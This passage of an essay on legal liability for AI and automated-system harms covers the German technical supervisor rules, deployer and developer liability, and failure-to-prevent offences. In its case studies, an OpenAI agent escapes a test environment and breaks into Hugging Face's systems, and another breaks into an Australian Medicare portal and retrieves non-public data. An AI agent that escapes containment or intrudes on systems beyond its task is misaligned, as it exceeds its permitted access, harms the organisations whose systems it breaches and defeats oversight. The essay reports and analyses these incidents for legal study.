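In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to show that someone had violated the statute, that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he intended the violation or knew of it. If a defendant produces evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, the prosecution must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

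Read literally, "authority to correct promptly" covers anyone with a stop button, but the Court's reasons seem to fit more senior people better. It called the standard "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect this of people who voluntarily take positions of authority in businesses that affect its health. It also put more weight on the duty to set up measures that prevent violations than on the duty to correct them. A night-shift employee can halt one system but can't redesign the alarms, hire a second person or delay a launch.

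The "powerless" defence would protect an employee whose stop control was broken, much as Fischer and Ravizza's account does. It would not obviously protect an executive who could have ordered a repair. The doctrine also applies only under certain public-welfare laws, chiefly those on food, drugs and medical devices. It might cover diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, but it would not cover most AI systems.

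### Germany's technical supervisor

Unlike either doctrine, Germany's Autonomous Driving Act was written for someone whose job is to halt a machine. It took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany*. The Act allows vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas of public roads, provided that each has a technical supervisor. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve driving manoeuvres for it.

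The bill gives the supervisor four duties:

- to approve an alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle proposes one and supplies enough data to judge it
- to deactivate the autonomous driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- to assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures they call for
- to contact the passengers at once, and make the scene safe, if the vehicle puts itself into a "minimal-risk condition"

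This last term is the German version of a safe state. Under the current law, it means the vehicle stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.

The duty to stop the vehicle therefore begins with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly but must be ready to respond at any time. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, adds that the supervisor is not a substitute for the driver. One person may supervise several vehicles if he or she can still perform the duties for each. The law sets no maximum, a gap that the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Navigating the future* points out. A test vehicle, however, needs constant monitoring by a driver or by a technical supervisor who is physically present, so the lighter duty would not have covered a car like Uber's.

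The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), sets demanding qualifications for supervisors. They need a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle and pass a reliability check, which they fail if they have more than three penalty points. Supervisors may use assistants who lack such a degree but have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The assistants must retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

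The ordinance also helps ensure that the supervisor can explain what happened. After a vehicle puts itself into the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why and whether it was necessary before letting the vehicle continue, and must document the result. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes or an accident occurs. The authorities can ask the keeper for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications.

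The law also makes a case like "Sharks" less likely. Before a vehicle can operate in an area, its keeper must prove that it can be deactivated there at all times, and the authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer true. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to bring itself to the minimal-risk condition. The keeper must also supply suitable rooms and computer systems. The supervisor is responsible for using the stop control, and the keeper and the manufacturer for making sure it works.

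### Who pays when the supervisor fails to act

If a driverless vehicle injures someone, the keeper and the supervisor are liable on different grounds. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), compares these grounds.

| | Ground of liability | Must the victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the vehicle | Strict liability for the risk of operating it | No; in general only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a software fault does not count |
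| Driver of an ordinary car | Fault | No; the law presumes fault, and the driver can rebut it |
| Technical supervisor | Breach of a supervisor's duties, at least through negligence | Yes, because the presumption against drivers does not apply |

The keeper must also take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

Suppose a driverless shuttle bus hits a cyclist without having sent its supervisor any signal. The supervisor had no duty to deactivate it and will probably owe nothing, while the keeper is liable regardless of fault. If the shuttle had signalled for deactivation in good time and the supervisor had ignored the signal, the supervisor would have breached a personal duty and could be liable alongside the keeper. In both cases the cyclist can claim from the keeper's insurer without first showing who was at fault.

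German law holds the person able to stop a system answerable for not stopping it, but only after a clear signal, and it doesn't make the victim's compensation depend on that person. This rule is much narrower than "whoever could have stopped it should answer", and fairer, because the supervisor knows when the duty begins. Its weakness is that it relies on the vehicle to detect its own failures. The Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert too late for anyone to act. German law requires the signal to leave enough time, so a late one would point to a fault in the vehicle.

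Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works. As of late April 2026, almost five years after the act took effect, no vehicle in Germany held the operating permit it created, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

### Whether the supervisor has to be a person

The government gave two reasons for requiring the supervisor to be a natural person. The first was diplomatic and had little to do with who deserves blame. International road traffic rules, chiefly the Vienna Convention of 1968, seemed to call for someone who could deactivate the vehicle. The second is closer to the argument for a named person. The government explained in its notes to the bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that no institution may hold the role, so that a company's internal organisation cannot interfere with the supervisor's duties.

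Bitkom, a German digital industry association with more than 2,300 member companies, proposes in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) that a company should also be able to serve as technical supervisor, with its employees carrying out the various tasks. Its model is the United Kingdom's "No User in Charge" operator, an organisation that oversees vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Bitkom argues that the present rule combines different jobs in one person and makes large fleets hard to run. It also objects that the required general engineering degree does not show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that requiring it keeps out capable staff.

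Bitkom's argument about degrees is reasonable, although its members would benefit from cheaper staffing. Talking to stranded passengers and judging whether a bus can safely cross a solid line take different skills, and neither obviously requires a degree in aerospace engineering, one of the qualifications the ordinance accepts. The proposal to let a company hold the role is more difficult. If the law named only the company, each employee could assume that a colleague was dealing with the signal, which is the problem Darley and Latané found among their students. A company could avoid this by recording who is on duty for each vehicle, and the law could require such records. The employee would then still have to explain a missed signal, while the company would hold the legal duty.

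Bitkom would go further and make the fleet operator mainly responsible for daily operation. It also argues from control, since the operator decides where the vehicles run, how to monitor and maintain them, and when to intervene.

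## The view that the organisation using the system should answer

Bitkom's argument from control applies well beyond driverless buses. A supervisor decides whether to stop a system during one shift. By then the deployer has decided what the system is for, what it may do, how many people watch it and what other work those people have. On this view, the deployer should answer first for the harm, whether or not the supervisor was careless too. Singapore's framework partly reflects this view, since deployers remain accountable under it even when they appoint overseers.

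### Control, profit and the means to pay

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency and asks one nurse to check the rankings while also answering the phones. The software puts a patient with sepsis last, and the nurse misses the error. The nurse made one mistake on a busy night, but the hospital chose the software, decided that one check was enough and gave the nurse two jobs. The hospital could have changed any of these decisions months earlier.

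DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes the same argument about AI agents: organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept. One of the paper's examples is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each of them, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. It is much easier to find out who made those three decisions than to say which of the 17,600 actions a supervisor should have caught. (OpenAI was also the developer, so the incident says little about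 what a mere customer would owe.)

The deployer also profits from the system. Uber put more cars on the road by cutting its crews from two people to one, and it seems unfair for a company to keep the savings from reducing supervision while an employee bears the losses. And a company can usually pay compensation, because it can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, whereas hardly any safety driver could compensate a family for a death.

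The security technologist Schneier (2026) notes in *AI and Liability* that a company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors. If the law excused the company when software wrote the summaries, he argues, the company would have a reason to replace its writers even if the software were no better or cheaper. He concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

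### Vicarious liability

The law already has a rule of this kind for human workers. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over on the job, the delivery company must normally pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. This is called vicarious liability, where one party pays for another's fault because of the relationship between them.

The rule covers only part of the hospital example. If the nurse was careless, the hospital is liable for that carelessness. But if the nurse did everything a careful nurse could have done and the software was wrong, no employee was at fault, so the hospital isn't liable under this rule. Nor does the rule make the hospital liable for the software's error. As the barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*, vicarious liability makes one person liable for the wrongs of another, and an AI system is not a legal person.

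To hold a hospital vicariously liable, a patient has to prove that an employee was at fault, and the nurse on duty is the obvious candidate. This is awkward for supervisors like the nurse, because the hospital pays only after a court has found them at fault.

English law offers two ways around this, according to a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published in July 2026. The first is to sue the deployer for its own negligence, for example in testing the software or staffing the ward. The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act (Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)). This wording leaves open which of the two companies would be liable.

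The second is a "non-delegable" duty, which an organisation cannot get rid of by giving the work to someone else. Hospitals have such a duty to treat their patients safely, and employers have one to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by AI even if it was not negligent in allowing its use. The patient in the example could then claim without proving anything against the nurse.

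If neither route is open, the victim may get nothing. Britain's strict liability for defective products probably covers AI only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it is built into a physical product. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a lawyer who belonged to the expert group behind the taskforce's new statement, says the statement isn't binding, although courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones.

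American lawyers expect courts to decide whether deployers are liable partly through agency law, by asking whether the deployer authorised what the system did. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an early case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it. Because the defendant was the supplier, the case shows that Schneier's preferred theory can be used against developers as well as deployers.

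### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have begun to hold companies directly responsible for what their AI systems tell people. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for just over C$1,600 and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

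Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (Schneier and others attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of its position.) Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

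Rivers found Air Canada itself negligent, so Moffatt did not have to identify an employee who should have corrected the chatbot. That is an advantage over vicarious liability. But Rivers didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved, so the decision doesn't show whether thorough testing would have been a defence. It also doesn't show whether Air Canada built or bought the chatbot, because the airline gave him no information about it. The decision is a weak precedent because it came from a small-claims body and the airline barely argued its case.

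### Google's search summaries

A German ruling has much fuller reasoning. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. A publisher had found that a search for its name plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary linked the publisher to companies it had nothing to do with. None of the web pages that Google cited made that connection.

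The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information.

Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law separates direct from indirect responsibility for interfering with someone's rights. A conventional search engine is only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, and generally has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible, which requires no proof of fault, because they regarded the summary as Google's own statement. The AI had weighed and arranged the material in its own words and added claims found in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. A narrower rule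 would also have left a gap in the publisher's protection, because the owners of the cited pages had never made the false claims and so could not be ordered to withdraw them.

Google argued that users could check its AI summaries by following the links, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that readers' ability to disprove a false statement doesn't normally excuse it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Their reply is also relevant to supervisors, because a deployer might make the same argument about its own employee, who could have checked.

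The judges were willing to consider a duty that starts only when someone complains. Google would have lost even on that basis, because it had received a complaint and could have compared the summary with its sources, but did not. Germany's technical supervisor also has a duty that begins with a clear signal, but in Google's case the duty would have fallen on the company.

The ruling is an interim injunction that bans Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The more important limit is that Google both developed and deployed the system. Schneier imagines a restaurant review site that offers AI summaries. If the site rented its model from another company, it would still have chosen to publish the summaries but could not change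 the algorithms, so only part of the Munich court's reasoning would apply to it.

### California's AB 316

California no longer allows the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The law began as bill AB 316.

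No defendant was known to have won with this argument, and the legislature wanted to rule it out before anyone did. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, *AB 316* (2025), gives Air Canada as its example of a company that tried it. The analysis also gives the usual economic reason for liability, that companies facing claims for careless design, testing or deployment will spend more on preventing harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and defendants may still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

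AB 316 therefore removes an excuse without deciding who pays. An injured person still has to prove negligence or another ground for liability, and a deployer may try to show that the developer was mostly at fault. The law is not aimed only at companies, and the word "used", read literally, might cover a supervisor whom the victim sues personally. That supervisor could not blame the AI's autonomy, but could show that the employer's staffing had left no realistic chance to intervene.

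### Naming an executive

A company can treat damages as a business expense, and they may never personally affect the managers who set the nurse's workload. One remedy is to make a named senior person answerable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, advises organisations to appoint an executive accountable for the risks of their AI use. This is only guidance, but British financial firms are bound by a similar approach under the Senior Managers Regime. It assigns responsibility for regulated activities to named individuals, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules.

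TSB, a British bank, provides an example involving ordinary software. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved its customers to a new IT system that a supplier called SABIS had helped to deliver. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, as did branch technology. The failures affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress (Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*). Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

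They also pursued Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, who was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. The Stack, citing the regulator's findings, reports that eight weeks before the move, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS's system for managing its own suppliers was fully developed and complied with the bank's outsourcing policy. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK’s first enforcement action*, he was the first person to face enforcement for breaching one of the regime's conduct rules for senior managers.

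Abarca answered for how he had managed a supplier, and an executive who buys an AI system is in a close position. The standard is also milder than the one in *Park*, because the regulator must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, not just that the outcome was bad. But the case took five years, and his fine was less than 0.2 percent of the bank's. It is hard to know how much a fine of that size deters other executives, who may care more about their reputations.

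The regime may also be weakest for the AI systems that are hardest to supervise. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a review of AI led by its executive director Sheldon Mills (FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026)). The review describes the regime as robust at the first three of five levels of autonomy, where AI mostly supports human decisions. It warns that at the last two, where people only approve or observe, opaque systems and models whose behaviour drifts over time could strain accountability (TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*). Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model itself. Yet CMS's *The Mills Review* notes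 that it is not yet settled what counts as a "reasonable step" for a manager whose AI system acts largely by itself.

### Systems the deployer did not build

This view assumes that the deployer has real control over the system, which critics doubt. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't inspect the training data or alter the model, and the supplier may update it in ways the hospital doesn't understand. Holding the hospital responsible for a hidden flaw seems like holding a nurse responsible for the hospital's staffing, since each has little control over the problem.

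Some deployers have also lost track of what they are running. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in large organisations and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by non-technical employees with simple tools, and practitioners found it hard to oversee every agent and its decisions. They were "terrified" of agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch". Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits from such fears, and ten interviews can't show how common the problem is.

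The study supports the critics only in part. Practitioners worried that an outside company's agent might connect to further agents without authorisation, and a deployer may have no way to detect those connections. But an agent without an owner is mostly the deployer's own doing, because these companies let employees create agents without recording who was responsible for each one. Almost all the practitioners first asked for an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active, and a company can require such an inventory whatever model it buys.

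Defenders of the view reply more generally that a deployer can control what a system is able to do without understanding its internal workings, by limiting its permissions. An agent that can draft a payment but not send one will do less damage, whatever is wrong with its model. DeBardeleben recommends giving agents only the access a task needs, testing their changes away from live systems, and keeping a means of stopping them that the agents themselves do not control. These precautions also help answer DeBardeleben's own worry that liability punishes the organisation afterwards but does not by itself block a harmful action. They work less well for systems that only give advice, because a diagnostic program with no permissions at all can still mislead a doctor.

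A deployer can also negotiate terms with the supplier, such as access to test results, warning of updates or a contribution to any losses. A national health service can probably get such terms, but a village clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's. The contract settles how the deployer and supplier divide the cost, but it doesn't bind the injured patient, who can still sue the deployer.

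Finally, a deployer can refuse to buy a system. Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, hoped that it would encourage companies to vet AI products before using them, and vetting has little point unless companies are willing to reject some products. However, the UK taskforce warns that professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. A clinic might therefore face a claim whether it rejects a diagnostic tool that most clinics have adopted or buys the tool and a hidden flaw harms a patient.

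The reply is convincing about the deployer's own choices, such as the nurse's two jobs or the agent with no owner. It is much weaker for a flaw that the deployer would not have found through careful testing. Making the hospital compensate the patient can still be fair then, because the hospital chose to use the software and can insure against its errors, but it would be wrong to call the hospital careless.

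## The view that the developer should answer

A flaw that the hospital would not have found through careful testing usually comes from the company that built the software. That company chose the training data, ran the tests and decided what the nurse would see on the screen. Defenders of this view think the developer should answer first for such a flaw, although they can accept that the hospital should answer for giving the nurse two jobs.

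### What only the developer can do

The developer normally knows the system best. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an inquiry after an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The resulting *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concludes that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do, how they behave and what new risks they pose. It also warns that even developers do not know the full extent of those risks. A hospital using the system usually knows even less, because it has neither the developer's test results nor the staff to interpret them.

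The developer also decides whether anyone can halt the system. If the patient-ranking software has no setting that returns the ward to manual ranking, a nurse can't add one during a shift. The EU AI Act requires the provider to design the stop control.

Many developers can also stop the system themselves. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can close one customer's account, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model from everyone. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI-enabled cyber threats*. That order depended on Anthropic's ability to cut off access.

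Singer's argument about the drowning child therefore applies to developers too. A company that learns a customer's agent is emptying strangers' bank accounts, and could end the agent's access within minutes, has the same reason to intervene as a supervisor beside a stop button. But a developer sees requests and replies, not what happens in the hospital or warehouse where the system is used, and with millions of users it will miss many problems unless someone reports them. Withdrawing a model from everyone may also halt systems that other people depend on.

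The developer loses the power to stop a model once it releases the model's weights for download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, pass on copies or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies or make anyone install the replacement. A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer grounds to sue people it can identify, but doesn't let it shut down their copies.

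Being unable to withdraw a downloadable model doesn't free its developer of all responsibility. When someone has lost control by the time of the harm, Fischer and Ravizza look for an earlier choice. Here that choice is the release, which the developer knew it could not undo. The developer therefore has more reason to test a downloadable model before release than a hosted one, which it can withdraw. Releasing the weights also gives the deployer more control. A hospital that runs them on its own computers can inspect them, decide when to update them, and switch the system off, so it has less excuse for blaming the supplier.

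### The OpenAI agent at Services Australia

The Australian break-in is an unusually clear case of a system that only the developer could have stopped. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

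OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent had read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was aggregated and later became public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent also got into three other systems in June.

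OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only in August. Its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he made the breach public a few days later (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

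OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. The official review found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate, though it called OpenAI's cooperation since constructive. It also criticised the government. Officials had procedures for malicious attacks but not for an agent that nobody had told to attack, and they were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they weren't sure whether it was new.

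In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, and calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

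At 4 a.m. on 19 June, Services Australia could have taken its portal offline, but it had no reason to. OpenAI had set the task, removed the safeguards and kept the means of halting the agent. The published record doesn't identify any OpenAI employee who was supposed to be watching, and singling one out would make little sense when the company had to search billions of runs to find the breach. The case is less useful for deciding between a developer and its customers, because OpenAI was also the deployer and the operator.

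### What the review recommends

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It held back the full report at first, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendations that concern AI companies most directly ask the government to:

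- exchange more information and staff with AI developers, and encourage them to do safety work in Australia
- consider mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of AI safety incidents such as misaligned behaviour or hacking by agents
- explore ways to support the reporting of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for companies that come forward
- consider changes to the criminal law

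The review also recommends that agencies share information faster, revise their crisis plans and rely less on old technology. A better-secured portal might have kept the agent out, so the government accepts some responsibility for prevention but not blame for the agent's behaviour.

The words "consider" and "explore" are not a commitment to pass a law, but Albanese has promised a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Compulsory reporting will probably meet little resistance, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome it and acknowledged that notification is currently voluntary (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The criminal law is more contentious. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review included the question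 of whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, and OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the breach, according to the Guardian's report cited by Bot Mutiny.

### Offences of failing to prevent harm

Information Age reports that one option is a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable precautions.

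Offences of this type already exist for human wrongdoing. In the United Kingdom, a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by someone acting for it. For the fraud offence, as Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the prosecution must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud, intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable in the circumstances. It has to prove this because it holds the evidence about its procedures.

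A British bribery case shows how hard the defence can be to prove. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, reported its former managing director for bribery. At its trial in 2018, it argued that a company of its size needed no elaborate controls because its staff worked in one open-plan office and its policies already required honesty. The jury convicted it. The judge imposed no punishment because the company was by then dormant, so the conviction served mainly as a warning to others.

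Australia has had a similar offence for the bribery of foreign officials since September 2024. Neither country's version covers AI, because the prosecution first has to show that a person committed a crime, and an AI agent isn't legally a person. Slabe proposes dropping that requirement and starting from the harm instead.

| | UK fraud offence | Slabe's proposal | Australian option |
|---|---|---|---|
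| Status | In force since September 2025 | One researcher's proposal | Under consideration |
| What sets it off | An associated person's fraud, meant to benefit the organisation | An AI system's conduct causes harm above a set threshold | An AI model engages in harmful conduct |
| Who can be guilty | A large organisation | A company that both developed and deployed the system | A company responsible for developing the model |
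| Precautions | The company must prove that its procedures were reasonable | The company must prove reasonable precautions and due diligence | The company failed to take reasonable steps; who must prove this is open |

Slabe counts internal use as deployment, so the proposal could cover a company testing its own agent. It would not cover a developer whose customer deployed the system, though the Australian wording might. The Medicare breach might not have caused enough harm to pass Slabe's threshold.

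Slabe considers a simpler reform proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. It would treat an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it, much as American law treats an employee's conduct as the employer's. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then make no difference to its guilt, and that a court would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere.

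A victim can already sue for damages, but may prefer not to. After the July break-in, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. But because Hugging Face didn't sue, no court examined OpenAI's precautions. A criminal court could examine them in public, and could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme.

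Lawyers disagree about how much a criminal offence would add. Taylor (2026) reports in *Humans or robots?* that Avinash Singh, an Australian criminal lawyer, doubts criminal law can hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, the legal academic Michael Duffy expects it would be hard to prove fault and show that a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow, another academic, thinks civil penalties would be much more useful. His model is workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues, in effect, that AI companies are too rich for fines to work, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

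Unpredictability is a better defence for some failures than for others. OpenAI may not have foreseen that an agent researching medical spending would break into this particular portal, but it could foresee that a capable agent with internet access and reduced safeguards might break into something. A court could reasonably ask for precautions against that general danger, such as alarms that go off within hours. Santow's graduated scheme would suit such failures better than a single serious offence, because most of them will be careless rather than reckless.

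### The EU's Product Liability Directive

As Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, criminal penalties don't compensate anyone, and civil law still has essential gaps, especially for model developers. The European Union has closed some of them. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

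The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

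Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has this control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The developer of a hosted diagnostic program therefore can't escape liability by showing that the program was safe when the hospital bought it. It may be liable if a later update made the program miss tumours, or if it never sent out a safety fix the program needed.

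Proof is the other big change. Suppose the program misses a patient's tumour and the patient sues the developer. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive helps in several ways:

- Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
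- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is so complex, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

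The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. But it, and not the patient, then has to explain how the program works.

Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party, such as a human supervisor, also contributed to the harm by an act or omission. If a doctor should have noticed the tumour and overruled the program but didn't, the patient can still recover the full loss from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor or the hospital under national law. If the careless supervisor is also the injured person, however, a court may reduce the compensation for the victim's own fault.

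Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of data. It excludes property people use only for work and data they use for professional purposes. Neither Services Australia nor Hugging Face could have used it, nor can a job applicant rejected by biased software.

It also depends on national legislation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a state is late, a patient there can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the state may have to pay compensation for the delay. Laws can differ even among states that meet the deadline, because the directive lets them limit the defence that nobody could have discovered the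 defect with the knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a great deal for AI, because developers often discover a model's behaviour only after release.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

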